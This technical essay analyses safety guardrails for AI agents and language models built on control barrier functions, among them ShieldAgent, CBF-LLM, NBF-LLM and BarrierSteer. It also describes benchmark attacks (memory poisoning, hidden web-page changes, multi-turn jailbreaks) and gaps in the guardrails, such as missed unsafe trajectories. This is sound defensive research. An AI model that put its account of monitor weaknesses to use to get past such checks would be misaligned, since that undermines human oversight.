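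If the minimum is 0.9, the rate is 0.5 per step and Ψ is now 0.96, the next action must keep the expected value of Ψ at 0.93 or higher. If Ψ starts above 0.9 and every action satisfies the condition, the average of Ψ over all possible runs stays at or above 0.9 at every step, although Ψ can still fall below 0.9 in a particular run.

### The rate

The rate γ is the share of the current margin that one step may use. It has no unit, so it stays the same when h changes from euros to cents, but it can change under other rescalings. A step that halves h reduces h² to a quarter, so γ = 0.5 for h corresponds to γ = 0.75 for h².

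As in the refund example, a higher γ lets the agent approach the boundary faster but leaves the safe set unchanged. The limit applies per step, not per hour, so the agent could make ten permitted refunds over a day or within a minute. A shop that wants time for a person to notice a problem needs a limit that also accounts for elapsed time.

A rate can also be too strict to satisfy. In an example from Lin and colleagues, with their constant ν set to 1, the system follows

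dx/dt = x(1 − x²) + xu,

where the controller chooses u between −1/4 and 1/4. The safe set is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and h = 1 − x². At the boundary the first term is zero, so a negative u pushes x back inside and the controller can keep the system safe.

Where x² = 0.5, h is also 0.5, and the outward drift is too strong for the controller to cancel. Even with its strongest correction, u = −1/4, h falls at a rate of 0.25. The choice α(h) = 0.5h permits exactly that rate. With α(h) = 0.25h, h may fall at no more than 0.125, so no available action satisfies the condition. Yet the state is safe, and the controller can still stop the system before it crosses the boundary.

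Lin and colleagues call this representational infeasibility, and a larger α fixes it here. A guardrail with too low a rate could likewise reject every action available to the agent, including waiting, if h falls while the agent waits.

### The tolerance

Scores from a judge model can vary a little for reasons unrelated to safety. A guardrail that blocked every action with any drop in the score would cause many unnecessary blocks, so its designer might allow a small fixed loss:

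h(next) ≥ h(now) − δ.

The tolerance δ has the same unit as h. Suppose h starts at 1 and δ is 0.05. If h falls by the permitted 0.05 at each step, it reaches 0 after 20 steps and −0.05 after 21, which is outside the safe set, although every step passes the check. The losses add up because the check compares each state only with the one before it.

After n steps, the check guarantees only that h is at least its starting value minus nδ. With δ = 0.1, the guarantee would cover 10 steps instead of 20. An agent that works for hundreds of steps needs a very small δ or a further requirement, the simplest being h(next) ≥ 0. If h is exact and the agent always has an action that satisfies both requirements, the system stays in the safe set and δ limits only how fast it can approach the boundary.

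h can fall by up to δ more than the rate permits, for example because the guardrail's prediction of the next state is slightly wrong. The combined condition is h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now) − δ. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames show that h then never falls below −δ/γ if it starts above that value and γ is greater than 0. The table gives the worst case when h starts at 1 and δ = 0.05.

| γ | First step after which h can be negative | Bound on how low h can go |
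|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | none |
| 0.1 | 11 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.05 |

A lower γ delays the first violation but allows a deeper one. When h is positive, a low γ protects the margin by permitting only small losses. When h is negative, the condition requires it to recover, and a low γ makes that recovery slow. The lowest point h can reach is where the required recovery, γ times the size of the deficit, equals the new loss δ. At γ = 0 there is no recovery, and the losses accumulate without limit. This bound is useful only if the guardrail can still enforce the condition after h becomes negative, which it can't do for a payment nobody can recall.

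### The risk bound

When the next state depends partly on chance, there may be no action that guarantees safety. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames give the example of a controller that picks a number u, where the next state is u plus a random error from a standard normal distribution. The state is safe if it lies between −1 and 1. Even with the best choice, u = 0, the system fails with a probability of about 32% at each step. Over ten steps, the probability of at least one failure is about 98%. For systems like this, a certificate can only put an upper limit on the probability of failure within a stated number of steps.

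Such a certificate again uses a function B that is high in dangerous states. It has to meet four conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at most b at every starting state.
- B is at least λ at every unsafe state, where λ is greater than b.
- From every state, the expected value of B after the next step is at most B(now) + k, where k is at least 0.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

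(b + kT)/λ.

*Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, a survey by Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), gives this bound. The proof of the bound uses supermartingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never more than their present value. An example is the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games.

A gambler who starts with 2 euros and can't go into debt has at most a 2% chance of ever holding 100. If the gambler stops on reaching 100, the average final amount still can't exceed 2 euros. A chance p of finishing with at least 100 contributes at least 100p to that average, so 100p ≤ 2. Ville's inequality (1939) is the general result that if a supermartingale W is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most its starting value divided by λ.

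B itself may rise by k per step on average, so it isn't necessarily a supermartingale. The proof therefore adds a reserve for the increases still to come. At step t, let

W(t) = B(t) + k(T − t).

Over the next step, B rises by at most k on average and the reserve shrinks by exactly k, so the expected value of W doesn't rise. W is never negative up to step T and starts at no more than b + kT. If the system reaches an unsafe state at any step up to T, B is at least λ, and so is W. Ville's inequality then gives the bound.

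For b = 0.02, k = 0.001 and λ = 1, the bound is 0.02 + 0.05, or 7%, at T = 50 and 12% at T = 100. From T = 980 onwards it is at least 100% and gives no information, although the system may still be fairly safe. With k = 0 the bound would be 2% for any number of steps, but Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues note that a function with k = 0 may not exist.

Unlike the tolerance δ, the number k limits the average rise in B per step. Suppose B is 0 at the start, and at each step the system has a 0.1% chance of jumping straight to an unsafe state where B is 1. The average rise is only 0.001, even though a single step can take B from 0 to 1. The formula bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe state at 5% over 50 steps, where the true probability is 4.9%, and at 100% over 1,000 steps, where the true probability is 63%.

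A stronger condition can give a more useful bound over long runs. Lavaei, Soudjani and Frazzoli require the expected next value of B to be at most κB(now) + k, where κ is below 1. If κ is at most 0.999 and the other numbers are as in the first example, their bound is

1 − 0.98 × 0.999^T.

This bound is 6.8% at T = 50 and 64% at T = 1,000. A wider gap between the starting and unsafe values of B improves the guarantee. An engineer can't widen the gap just by choosing a larger λ, because B must be at least λ at every unsafe state. Multiplying B by 10 doesn't help either, because b, k and λ all grow by the same factor.

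Engineers usually get B by subtracting a safety score h from its highest possible value. This doesn't work if h has no highest value, as with the distance to an obstacle. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* removes this requirement by using Freedman's inequality, which instead needs limits on the variance of h from step to step and on how far h can fall below its expected value in a single step.

Suppose h starts at 5, never exceeds 10 and doesn't fall on average. Over 100 steps, Ville's inequality bounds the probability that h becomes negative at 50%. If h also never lands more than 1 below its expected value and has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 per step, Freedman's inequality lowers the bound to about 0.3%. Much of the apparent risk in a bound can therefore come from information about h that the proof doesn't use.

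*Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (Feng, An and Xu, 2025) calls the bound itself a "probability threshold". In the simplest form of its certificate, the barrier function is at most p at the start, is at least 1 at unsafe states, and doesn't rise on average, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most p.

They also show that a bound of p on the risk becomes p/q once someone has observed events in the run that had a probability of at least q. A 2% bound becomes 4% after an observation that half of all runs would produce, and 40% after one that only 5% would produce. A low bound across all runs therefore doesn't guarantee a low risk in a run that has already taken an unusual course.

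The table sets out the unit and effect of each quantity, and what a proof establishes when its conditions hold.

| Quantity | Unit | Effect of raising it | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level c | Same as h, such as euros | Stricter: fewer states are acceptable | h stays at or above c, if it starts there and every step satisfies the condition for h − c |
| Rate γ | None (share of the margin per step) | Looser: the system may approach the boundary faster | h stays at or above 0, if it starts there and γ is above 0 and at most 1 |
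| Tolerance δ | Same as h, per step | Looser: the margin can run out in fewer steps | After n steps, h is at least its starting value minus nδ |
| Risk bound (b + kT)/λ | Probability | Looser: a higher chance of failure is acceptable | The chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is no higher than the bound |

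## ShieldAgent and its threshold ε

ShieldAgent checks each action of a web agent against written safety policies, such as a company handbook or the EU's AI Act. It computes one probability for taking the action and another for not taking it, and the threshold ε is the smallest difference it accepts. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) says that the control barrier certificate inspired this comparison. The practical effect of ε depends largely on whether the rules forbid or permit actions.

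### From a handbook to logical rules

Policy documents are long and differ in structure, so Chen and colleagues first have GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, split them into separate policies. Each policy comes with the definitions of its terms, the cases it covers and a reference to its source. GPT-4o then translates the policies into rules made of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at a given step. One example comes from the handbook of GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. The policy protects confidential information from unauthorised use, and one of the resulting rules is

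(is_confidential_data AND NOT is_authorized_user) IMPLIES NOT delete_data.

Here delete_data is an action predicate, because it describes what the agent does, while the other two are state predicates. The rules use linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "next" and "until", so a rule can also constrain the order of events.

Some of ShieldAgent's rules, called physical rules, connect facts about the state without constraining any action. For example, a dataset containing private information counts as "red data" under GitLab's policy. ShieldAgent includes these rules because a tool may get a predicate wrong, and related facts could then help correct it.

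The first translations can be vague or redundant, so GPT-4o revises them in two alternating stages. One stage splits compound rules and replaces predicates that nobody could check from the agent's observations, and the other merges duplicates. To find the vaguest rules first, the software measures how similar each predicate is in meaning to the others, assuming that a concrete predicate resembles few others. Human experts can correct the final rules, but the method doesn't require it, so a mistranslated rule can remain.

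The software then groups the rules by action into "rule circuits." Deleting data and buying a product are largely unrelated, so each gets its own circuit. ShieldAgent checks only the circuit for the agent's proposed action.

### Finding out which predicates are true

ShieldAgent needs a truth value for every state predicate in the circuit before it can apply the rules. A language model plans how to get these values, using stored plans that worked for similar actions as examples. ShieldAgent can search the agent's history, ask a yes-or-no question about some content, or call a moderation service that detects harmful text, images, audio or video. Two small fine-tuned models handle the searches and yes-or-no questions. ShieldAgent then generates code that checks each rule.

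For the deletion rule, a search might find that the page labels the data confidential, and a yes-or-no check might find that the user has no authorisation. Code then applies the rule to these findings. This logical step is exact, but the result is only as reliable as the models that supply the facts. If a model wrongly classifies the user as authorised, the code will apply the rule correctly and still find that the deletion complies.

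In a summary for general readers, Chen and colleagues contrast this approach with tools that look only for bad words or obvious mistakes. ShieldAgent can identify the rule an action violates, so a person can look up the policy behind it and check whether the rule or the facts were wrong.

### Weighted rules

ShieldAgent gives each rule r a weight θ_r and combines the rules in a Markov logic network, a probability model in which violating a rule makes a situation less probable but not impossible. It uses weights because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, or may matter more for one action than for another, so blocking every action that violates a rule could cause many unnecessary blocks.

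The model works with "worlds". A world assigns true or false to every predicate in the circuit. Its probability depends on the total weight of the rules it satisfies, as the paper's equation 4 states:

P(world) = (1/Z) · exp(Σ θ_r · I_r).

I_r is 1 if the world satisfies rule r and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A world that violates a rule of weight 2 is e² (about 7.4) times less probable than one that differs only in satisfying it. A rule with infinite weight would be absolute.

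ShieldAgent compares two worlds in which the state predicates have the same values. In one the agent takes the action, and in the other it doesn't. According to equation 5, the action is safe if and only if

P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ ε.

These probabilities measure how well each option fits the weighted rules. They don't estimate how likely the agent is to act or how likely the action is to cause harm.

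ShieldAgent argues for using a difference because the absolute probability of a world is "usually unstable", so a threshold on it might block many safe actions. The deletion rule, for example, has three predicates, which allow eight worlds, and only one of them violates the rule. With a weight of 2, Z is 7e² + 1, or about 52.7, and the world in which an authorised user deletes confidential data has a probability of 0.14. Adding ten unrelated predicates to the circuit would multiply the number of worlds by 1,024 and reduce the probability of the same deletion to about 0.00014, so no single threshold on this probability could suit both circuits.

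The comparison with not acting solves this problem as long as only the sign of the difference matters. The authorised deletion is as probable as leaving the data alone, however many unrelated predicates the circuit contains, so the difference is 0 in both circuits. The comparison also doesn't count existing problems against an action. If someone has already mislabelled a dataset, both worlds violate the same physical rule, so the violation doesn't make a harmless action look worse. Both are good reasons to prefer a comparison to a threshold on the probability of a single world.

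### An absolute test in disguise

The analysis from here to the benchmark results follows from the published equations, but the paper doesn't contain it.

Equation 4 writes P(act) as a probability given the values of the state predicates. Read this way, only two worlds are possible, and their probabilities add up to 1. Let S₁ be the total weight of the rules satisfied if the agent acts, S₀ the total if it doesn't, and Δ = S₁ − S₀. Then

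P(act) = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₀),

and the difference in equation 5 is

P(act) − P(do not act) = (e^S₁ − e^S₀) / (e^S₁ + e^S₀) = tanh(Δ/2).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. The safety score therefore depends only on how much rule weight the agent gains or loses by acting.

Because the two probabilities add up to 1, their difference is 2P(act) − 1. This difference is at least ε exactly when P(act) is at least (1 + ε)/2, so the relative test is equivalent to an absolute test on P(act).

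| ε | Lowest P(act) allowed | Lowest Δ allowed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| −0.1 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

Suppose an action violates one rule of weight 2 and gains nothing. Its score is tanh(−1), or −0.76. A second violation of the same weight lowers the score to −0.96 and a third to −0.995, so serious and very serious violations get similar scores. With ε = −0.1, ShieldAgent allows actions that violate rules with a total weight of up to about 0.2. With ε = −0.8, the limit is about 2.2, so it would allow the action with one violation.

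The paper also describes equation 4 as the probability of the whole world, which suggests that Z sums over all possible worlds, as in the example with eight worlds. The authors' concern about instability makes more sense on this reading, because unrelated predicates don't affect the conditional probability. The difference then keeps the same sign but equals tanh(Δ/2) multiplied by the combined probability of the two worlds being compared, so its size depends on the circuit.

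In the circuit with eight worlds, an unauthorised deletion has a probability of 0.019 and leaving the data alone has a probability of 0.140. The difference is −0.121, so ε = −0.1 blocks the deletion. Adding one unrelated predicate halves both probabilities, so the difference becomes −0.061 and the same ε allows the deletion. At ε = 0, both readings always give the same verdict. At any other value, equation 5 either amounts to a threshold on P(act) or still has the instability it was meant to avoid.

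### Rules that forbid and rules that permit

The three GitLab rules that the paper works through forbid deleting confidential data without authorisation, creating illegal content, and sending the user information that is inconsistent with its source. An agent that does nothing satisfies every prohibition, so an agent that acts can violate some of them but can't satisfy more.

If all the rules are prohibitions and no weight is negative, Δ is never above 0. A fully compliant action scores exactly 0, so any positive ε blocks every action.

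At ε = 0, ShieldAgent blocks every action that violates a rule with a positive weight, however small. The authors wanted to soften this strict check, and the size of the weights matters only when ε is negative. They describe ε as setting the size of a tolerable region, which fits a negative value. They also advise users to choose a higher ε for more critical safety needs, but if all the rules are prohibitions, this advice works only up to ε = 0.

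Rules that permit actions change this. In the prompt for translating policies, the authors show GPT-4o how to express the policy that only authorised users can access personal data:

(is_authorized AND has_legitimate_need) IMPLIES access_personal_data.

The agent violates this rule if it doesn't access the data when the user has authorisation and a legitimate need. The rule's weight then counts in favour of acting, and if that weight is 2, the authorised access scores +0.76. With this rule, ShieldAgent can allow some actions at a positive ε.

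However, the formula doesn't express the policy. If the user has no authorisation, the condition before IMPLIES is false, and the rule holds whether or not the agent accesses the data. An unauthorised access therefore scores 0, and ShieldAgent allows it at ε = 0 unless another rule forbids it. A correct translation would put the action first: access_personal_data IMPLIES (is_authorized AND has_legitimate_need). This version is a prohibition, so an authorised access would again score 0.

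The table compares five actions under the conditional reading.

| Rules that affect the action | Score | ε = −0.1 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Permission of weight 2 | 0.76 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Violated prohibition of weight 2 | −0.76 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Violated prohibition of weight 0.1 | −0.05 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
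| Permission of weight 3 and violated prohibition of weight 2 | 0.46 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The first row shows the effect of making ε positive. When ε is 0 or below, the agent may do anything that no rule forbids, but when ε is above 0, it may act only if a rule favours the action. A positive threshold could suit critical uses, and it is a sensible reading of the paper's advice. But the policy documents would need to permit everything the agent is supposed to do, and handbooks often don't mention ordinary actions.

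In the last row, the permission outweighs the prohibition. For example, one rule might permit support staff to read customer records while another forbids reading the records of customers who have withdrawn their consent. With these weights, ShieldAgent would let a staff member's agent read such a record unless ε were above 0.46. But a threshold that high would also block actions supported only by a permission of weight 0.9.

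Physical rules have no effect on the score under this reading. They contain no action, so the two worlds either both satisfy a given rule or both violate it, and its weight cancels. An existing problem therefore doesn't count against a harmless action, but the rules also can't correct a mistaken predicate. Suppose a physical rule classifies all private data as red data, and another rule forbids exporting red data. If a tool reports that a dataset is private but not red, the physical rule shows that the tool has made a mistake, yet the export still scores 0. ShieldAgent would have to consider worlds in which the tool's answer was wrong to use that information, but equation 5 keeps all the answers fixed.

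### Training without a margin

ShieldAgent's weights start at random values and then change during training on actions labelled safe (y = 1) or unsafe (y = −1). If s is the score P(act) − P(do not act), the penalty for each action is

max(0, −y · s).

The penalty is zero whenever the score has the correct sign. The usual version of this loss, max(0, 1 − y · s), has a margin, so it also penalises correct scores that are too close to 0. Without a margin, a safe action that scores 0.01 gets the same zero penalty as one that scores 0.9.

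This makes any ε other than 0 hard to interpret. Suppose an unsafe action violates a single rule. The score is about −0.07 if the rule has a weight of 0.15, and about −0.15 if the weight is 0.3. The penalty is zero in both cases, but ε = −0.1 allows the action when the weight is 0.15 and blocks it when the weight is 0.3.

The loss is also zero if every weight is 0, but then all actions score 0 and the model can't tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Training can push weights toward 0. Suppose ten unsafe actions and one safe action violate the same rule and no other, perhaps because a tool got a fact wrong in the safe case. While the rule's weight θ is positive, the unsafe actions add no penalty, but the safe one adds tanh(θ/2), which shrinks as θ falls toward 0. If the loss had a margin of 0.5 (the usual loss has a margin of 1), the ten unsafe actions would keep the weight at about 1.1.

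How much this matters in practice depends on the starting weights and the length of training. Longer training could even make the guardrail worse by shrinking the weights of useful rules that have occasional exceptions.

Rare violations cause a different problem. If no action in the training data violates a prohibition, the prohibition's weight has no effect on the scores, and training leaves it at its random starting value. A very serious prohibition could therefore end up with a small weight, or even a negative one, since the paper states no restriction on the sign. If the weight were negative, violating the rule would raise the score.

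### Two options instead of two moments

The condition on a control barrier function compares each state with the next, so the inequalities can be chained together to give a proof for the whole run. Equation 5 instead compares two options at the same moment.

Chen and colleagues treat not acting as the current state and write that their condition "guarantees the safety of the action sequence from a dynamic perspective". But the state predicates are the same on both sides of the comparison, so the calculation doesn't include what the action will change. After the action, ShieldAgent fills in new truth values and computes two new probabilities, but no inequality connects them to the earlier ones. The paper doesn't define a safe set of states or prove that the agent stays in one.

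Suppose the payments assistant, which has a daily cap of 500 euros per recipient, has a rule that forbids any single transfer above 500 euros. Three transfers of 200 euros to the same supplier each score 0, so at ε = 0 ShieldAgent allows all of them, for a total of 600 euros. If the rule instead forbids any transfer that would bring the day's total to a recipient above 500 euros, the third transfer violates it. ShieldAgent can search the agent's history, so it could find the earlier transfers and add them up.

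Under the second rule, the assistant stays within the cap if the rule has a positive weight, the totals are correct, ε = 0 and no permission outweighs the rule. A simple guardrail that adds up transfers works for the same reason. The probabilities add nothing to this guarantee, and a negative ε can remove it.

A negative ε works somewhat like a per-step tolerance, because small violations can accumulate. At ε = −0.1, the agent may violate rules with a total weight of about 0.2 at each step, which could add up to about 10 over 50 steps.

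ShieldAgent claims only that control barrier certificates inspired its condition. It borrows the idea of judging an action by the difference it makes, which is useful even without an invariance proof. But readers who know the original theorem shouldn't expect the same guarantee from equation 5.

### How well ShieldAgent detected violations

To test ShieldAgent, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from six web environments: a shopping site, a content management system, Reddit, GitLab, a map service and the customer management program SuiteCRM. They ran an existing web agent on 960 instructions that involved some safety risk and recorded its trajectories, the complete sequences of observations and actions. The paper's breakdown by environment lists 1,555 safe and 1,555 unsafe trajectories, but elsewhere the paper describes all 3,110 as unsafe. Human annotators reviewed the labels and the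 violated policies.

The unsafe trajectories come from two kinds of attack, each meant to make the agent violate at least one of the extracted policies. The agent-based attack puts misleading examples in the agent's memory or knowledge base, and the environment-based attack makes hidden changes to a web page. The benchmark therefore tests how well a guardrail detects violations of known policies, but gives little evidence of how well it detects harmful actions that the policies don't cover.

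The authors compared ShieldAgent with three other guardrails and gave all of them the same policies. The first used a single prompt to get GPT-4o's verdict on the whole trajectory. The second, "rule traverse", queried GPT-4o about each rule separately and flagged the trajectory if any answer indicated a violation. The third was GuardAgent (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to turn safety requests into a plan and then into code that checks the agent's actions.

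Each cell in the table gives two percentages, the first for agent-based attacks and the second for environment-based attacks. The paper reports accuracy and the false positive rate, which is the share of safe trajectories flagged as unsafe. The last column is calculated from those two figures, assuming each accuracy figure weights safe and unsafe trajectories equally.

| Guardrail | Accuracy | Safe trajectories flagged | Unsafe trajectories missed (calculated) |
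|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 73.3 / 75.8 | 7.6 / 6.6 | about 46 / 42 |
| Rule traverse | 82.0 / 81.6 | 18.1 / 15.0 | about 18 / 22 |
| GuardAgent | 81.4 / 84.8 | 14.3 / 10.7 | about 23 / 20 |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4 / 91.7 | 5.6 / 4.0 | about 14 / 13 |

ShieldAgent did best on both kinds of error, but it still missed roughly one unsafe trajectory in eight. The "high recall of 90.1%" reported in the abstract is the average share of violated rules that ShieldAgent identified, not the share of unsafe trajectories it caught.

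The error rates are also per trajectory, so they aren't comparable with rates per action, such as those for auto mode. A trajectory contains many actions, and the guardrail can make a mistake on each one. Half of the trajectories are unsafe, a much higher share than there would normally be in use.

According to the abstract, ShieldAgent also outperformed earlier methods by 11.3% on average, with 64.7% fewer model queries and 58.2% less time. All three figures match a comparison with rule traverse, and the 11.3% is a relative improvement, equal to about 9 percentage points. GuardAgent was more accurate on average than rule traverse, and ShieldAgent beat GuardAgent by about 8 points with 27% fewer queries. ShieldAgent averaged 32 seconds per trajectory, compared with 6.5 for the single prompt. All the comparison methods used GPT-4o, so the gaps might differ with current models.

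ShieldAgent also had the highest accuracy on three existing benchmarks, for which the authors had to collect policies and trajectories themselves. It scored 91.1% on ST-WebAgentBench, which tests web agents under simple safety constraints, 94.1% on VWA-Adv, which contains attacks through text and images, and 86.9% on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for general agents. Its false positive rates were between 3.4% and 4.4%. According to a note in the appendix, the detailed AgentHarm results were "slightly perturbed" by 0.1 in alternating directions. The authors don't explain why, but such a small change wouldn't affect the ranking.

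These results support the system as a whole, but they don't show how much equation 5 contributes. ShieldAgent flagged far fewer safe trajectories than rule traverse, which the authors hoped weighted rules would achieve. But it also had its own search tools, fine-tuned models and stored plans. The experiments don't include a version of ShieldAgent with absolute rules or one with a threshold on the raw probability.

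The main text and the result tables also don't give the value of ε or compare different values. The project page of Chen and colleagues only outlines the method and doesn't give a value either. If the rules were all prohibitions with nonnegative weights, a positive ε would have flagged every safe trajectory, but the false positive rates were low. So either ε was 0 or negative, or many safe actions gained weight from permissions or negatively weighted rules. The results don't indicate which, and no published data show how changing ε would affect the two error rates.

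In a further experiment, the guardrails checked a web agent's actions step by step and gave it feedback. The authors measured the share of completed tasks in which the agent had followed the policies. With ShieldAgent, this share rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab and from 67.9% to 80.5% on the map service, and it was higher than with any other guardrail in all six environments. The agent still violated a policy in about half of the completed GitLab tasks. Missing rules, wrong facts, the choice of ε or an agent that didn't follow the feedback could each have contributed. The authors don't report how many tasks the agent completed with each guardrail, so it's unclear whether better compliance meant fewer completed tasks.

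## Barrier functions learned from text and hidden states

ShieldAgent compares acting with not acting at a single moment. Other systems stay closer to the original theorem by treating a language model's output as a state that evolves over time and testing how a safety score changes as it does. CBF-LLM filters tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, and NBF-LLM filters conversation turns. Two control papers, from 2025 and 2026, steer a mathematical model of the network through its first token. BarrierSteer corrects the network's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, as it generates text.

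All of these systems evaluate text or the internal states that lead to it, whereas ShieldAgent evaluates tool actions. A tool call is also text, so a token filter could in principle score one, but these scores measure properties such as toxicity. They would not show that the payments assistant's third transfer of 200 euros breaks its daily cap, because it reads exactly like the first two.

### Filtering tokens and turns

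A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and choosing one. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) treat the text so far as the state and the addition of a token as an action. They combine Llama 3, which writes the text, with RoBERTa, a smaller language model. The filter intervenes in the choice of tokens without retraining Llama 3. In a later paper, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), they add that the filter can use an existing model that evaluates the desired property.

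Such a filter can apply the discrete barrier condition to each candidate token. Suppose the text so far scores h = 0.6 and the rate γ is 0.5, so the text must score at least 0.3 after the next token. If three candidate tokens would bring the score to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.1, the filter removes the third and the model chooses between the other two. A filter that tested only h ≥ 0 would allow all three, and the model might then reach a passage with no acceptable continuation. Miyaoka and Inoue report that their method reduced the number of interventions.

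*RBCBF* (2026) deals with such dead ends by going back. It treats a violation as the result of risk that built up over the preceding text and uses this build-up to choose where to intervene. *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions* (Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka) applies CBF-LLM to keeping a chatbot on its topic.

NBF-LLM works on whole conversations because a filter that checks one message at a time can miss a harmful request spread over several innocent-looking turns. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) represent the conversation as a state that changes with every turn. A neural network serves as the barrier function, which the system uses to detect and filter harmful messages. The threshold is a level of the function's score that sets how close a conversation may come to the learned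 boundary.

Hu and colleagues describe the goal as "invariant safety", but proving invariance would require a correct model of how conversations develop and a verified barrier function. They claim that, in practice, NBF-LLM defends better than other guardrails and offers a better trade-off among safety, helpfulness and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

In August 2026, Miah, Anika and colleagues compared their own defence, *TRACE*, with six existing ones, including NBF-LLM at a threshold of 0. TRACE trains a model to reason about where a conversation is heading before it answers. The test used seven kinds of multi-turn attack on 120 harmful behaviours. On average, the attacks succeeded 74.9% of the time against the undefended model, 31.4% against the strongest existing defence and 14.5% against TRACE. The average success rate against NBF-LLM was therefore at least 31.4%, and NBF-LLM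 can have beaten TRACE on at most one of the seven attacks.

The comparison somewhat favours TRACE, because its training data included conversations from five of the seven kinds of attack. It also tests NBF-LLM only at a threshold of 0. A stricter threshold might have stopped more attacks but refused more harmless conversations, and the size of that trade-off can't be measured from one threshold.

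### Control through the first token

The original barrier condition uses rates of change, whereas a language model computes in separate layers. But in many networks, each layer adds a change to the numbers it receives. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* that this resembles the standard way of solving a differential equation in small time steps. Moving through the layers then corresponds to moving through time.

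*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) applies this idea to language models. The state is the set of vectors that represent the tokens, and the controller may change only the first vector. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method, describes h as a threshold minus the toxicity score that a classifier gives the last token. With a threshold of 0.5, a toxicity score of 0.3 gives h = 0.2. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter.

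A change to the first token affects h only after it has influenced the last token. As with a robot's position, the solution is to include the rate of change in the condition that a safety filter enforces.

Silvestre and colleagues prove that control over the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild assumptions a control barrier function. This is a strong result about control, since engineers working on cars and robots often struggle to find an h that the available actions can keep above zero. But the proof doesn't show that a toxicity score is accurate. A classifier that rated politely worded threats as harmless could also qualify, and the filter would then keep the text within the wrong set.

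### Keeping a strict margin

The condition lets h come as close to zero as it likes, so a small error in the model could be enough to cross the threshold. Singh and colleagues want h to stay above a margin ε and to return to a higher target, h_c, whenever it falls below that target. They use a barrier Lyapunov function V, which grows without limit as h approaches ε. The simplest of their examples is

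V(h) = ε/(h − ε).

The filter requires V to fall toward its value at the target:

dV/dt ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h_c)),

where β sets the speed of recovery. With their values of ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, this V requires h to rise at a rate of at least 0.1 when h is 0.2. At h = 0.4, h may fall at a rate of up to 0.3. If the starting conditions and the model's other assumptions hold, h never drops below its starting value or 0.3, whichever is lower.

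The filter can get the same floor by applying an ordinary barrier condition to h − 0.3. The refund guardrail kept 100 euros in reserve in the same way.

Singh and colleagues compared their filter with the ordinary one in 150 simulated runs of a transformer with two tokens. The median of the lowest h in each run was 0.340 with their filter and 0.080 with the ordinary one. Much of this difference may come from their filter's higher target rather than from V, because the ordinary filter's target was only h ≥ 0. Their filter also used far more control effort, averaging 24.2 compared with 0.43.

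No run crossed the toxicity threshold under either filter, but 1.3% of the runs with the new filter fell below the margin that the theorem guarantees. A plausible cause, according to the paper, is that the theorem assumes continuous correction, while the simulation corrected at intervals. With a hostile disturbance of size 0.1 added to the control signal, h fell below zero in 18% of runs with the new filter and 55% with the old one. At 0.2, the figures were 65% and 78%.

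The paper makes no claim about deployed language models, which have a fixed number of layers and choose tokens partly at random. Its margin does help with one kind of error in the score, which arises because the method needs a smooth classifier and may have to use a smooth copy of the real one. If their scores never differ by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 for the copy leaves at least 0.07 for the original. Nobody has a similar bound on the difference between a classifier's score and what a text means.

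### Correcting the hidden state

BarrierSteer, from *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to ordinary language models. It uses the model's hidden state at layer 20 as the state of the system. The hidden state is a long list of numbers that the network computes at each token, and it reflects the prompt and all the text so far.

The barrier function h is learned from labelled examples. To produce them, Tran and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on each language model, using 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard set of tests, and kept another 80 for evaluation. A classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe, and every token's hidden state received the label of the whole response. This produced about 2.75 million examples per model. An unsafe response may begin with harmless words, and the hidden states for those words are still labelled unsafe.

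They then trained four small neural networks to give safe hidden states scores of at least 0. Each unsafe state should get a score below 0 by a margin from at least one of the four. ShieldAgent's training has no such margin. A smooth formula combines the four scores into one that is never higher than the lowest of them. This trains h to separate safe states from unsafe ones, but doesn't test whether the barrier inequality holds from one token to the next.

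While the model writes, BarrierSteer leaves a hidden state alone if it scores at least δ, a level that the paper calls the safety threshold and sets to 0. Otherwise it makes the smallest correction that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h − δ),

and the model continues writing from the corrected state. The correction may change the hidden state in any direction, so one almost always exists. A direct formula gives the answer, which keeps the method fast. In one test, generating the responses took 39 seconds instead of 35.

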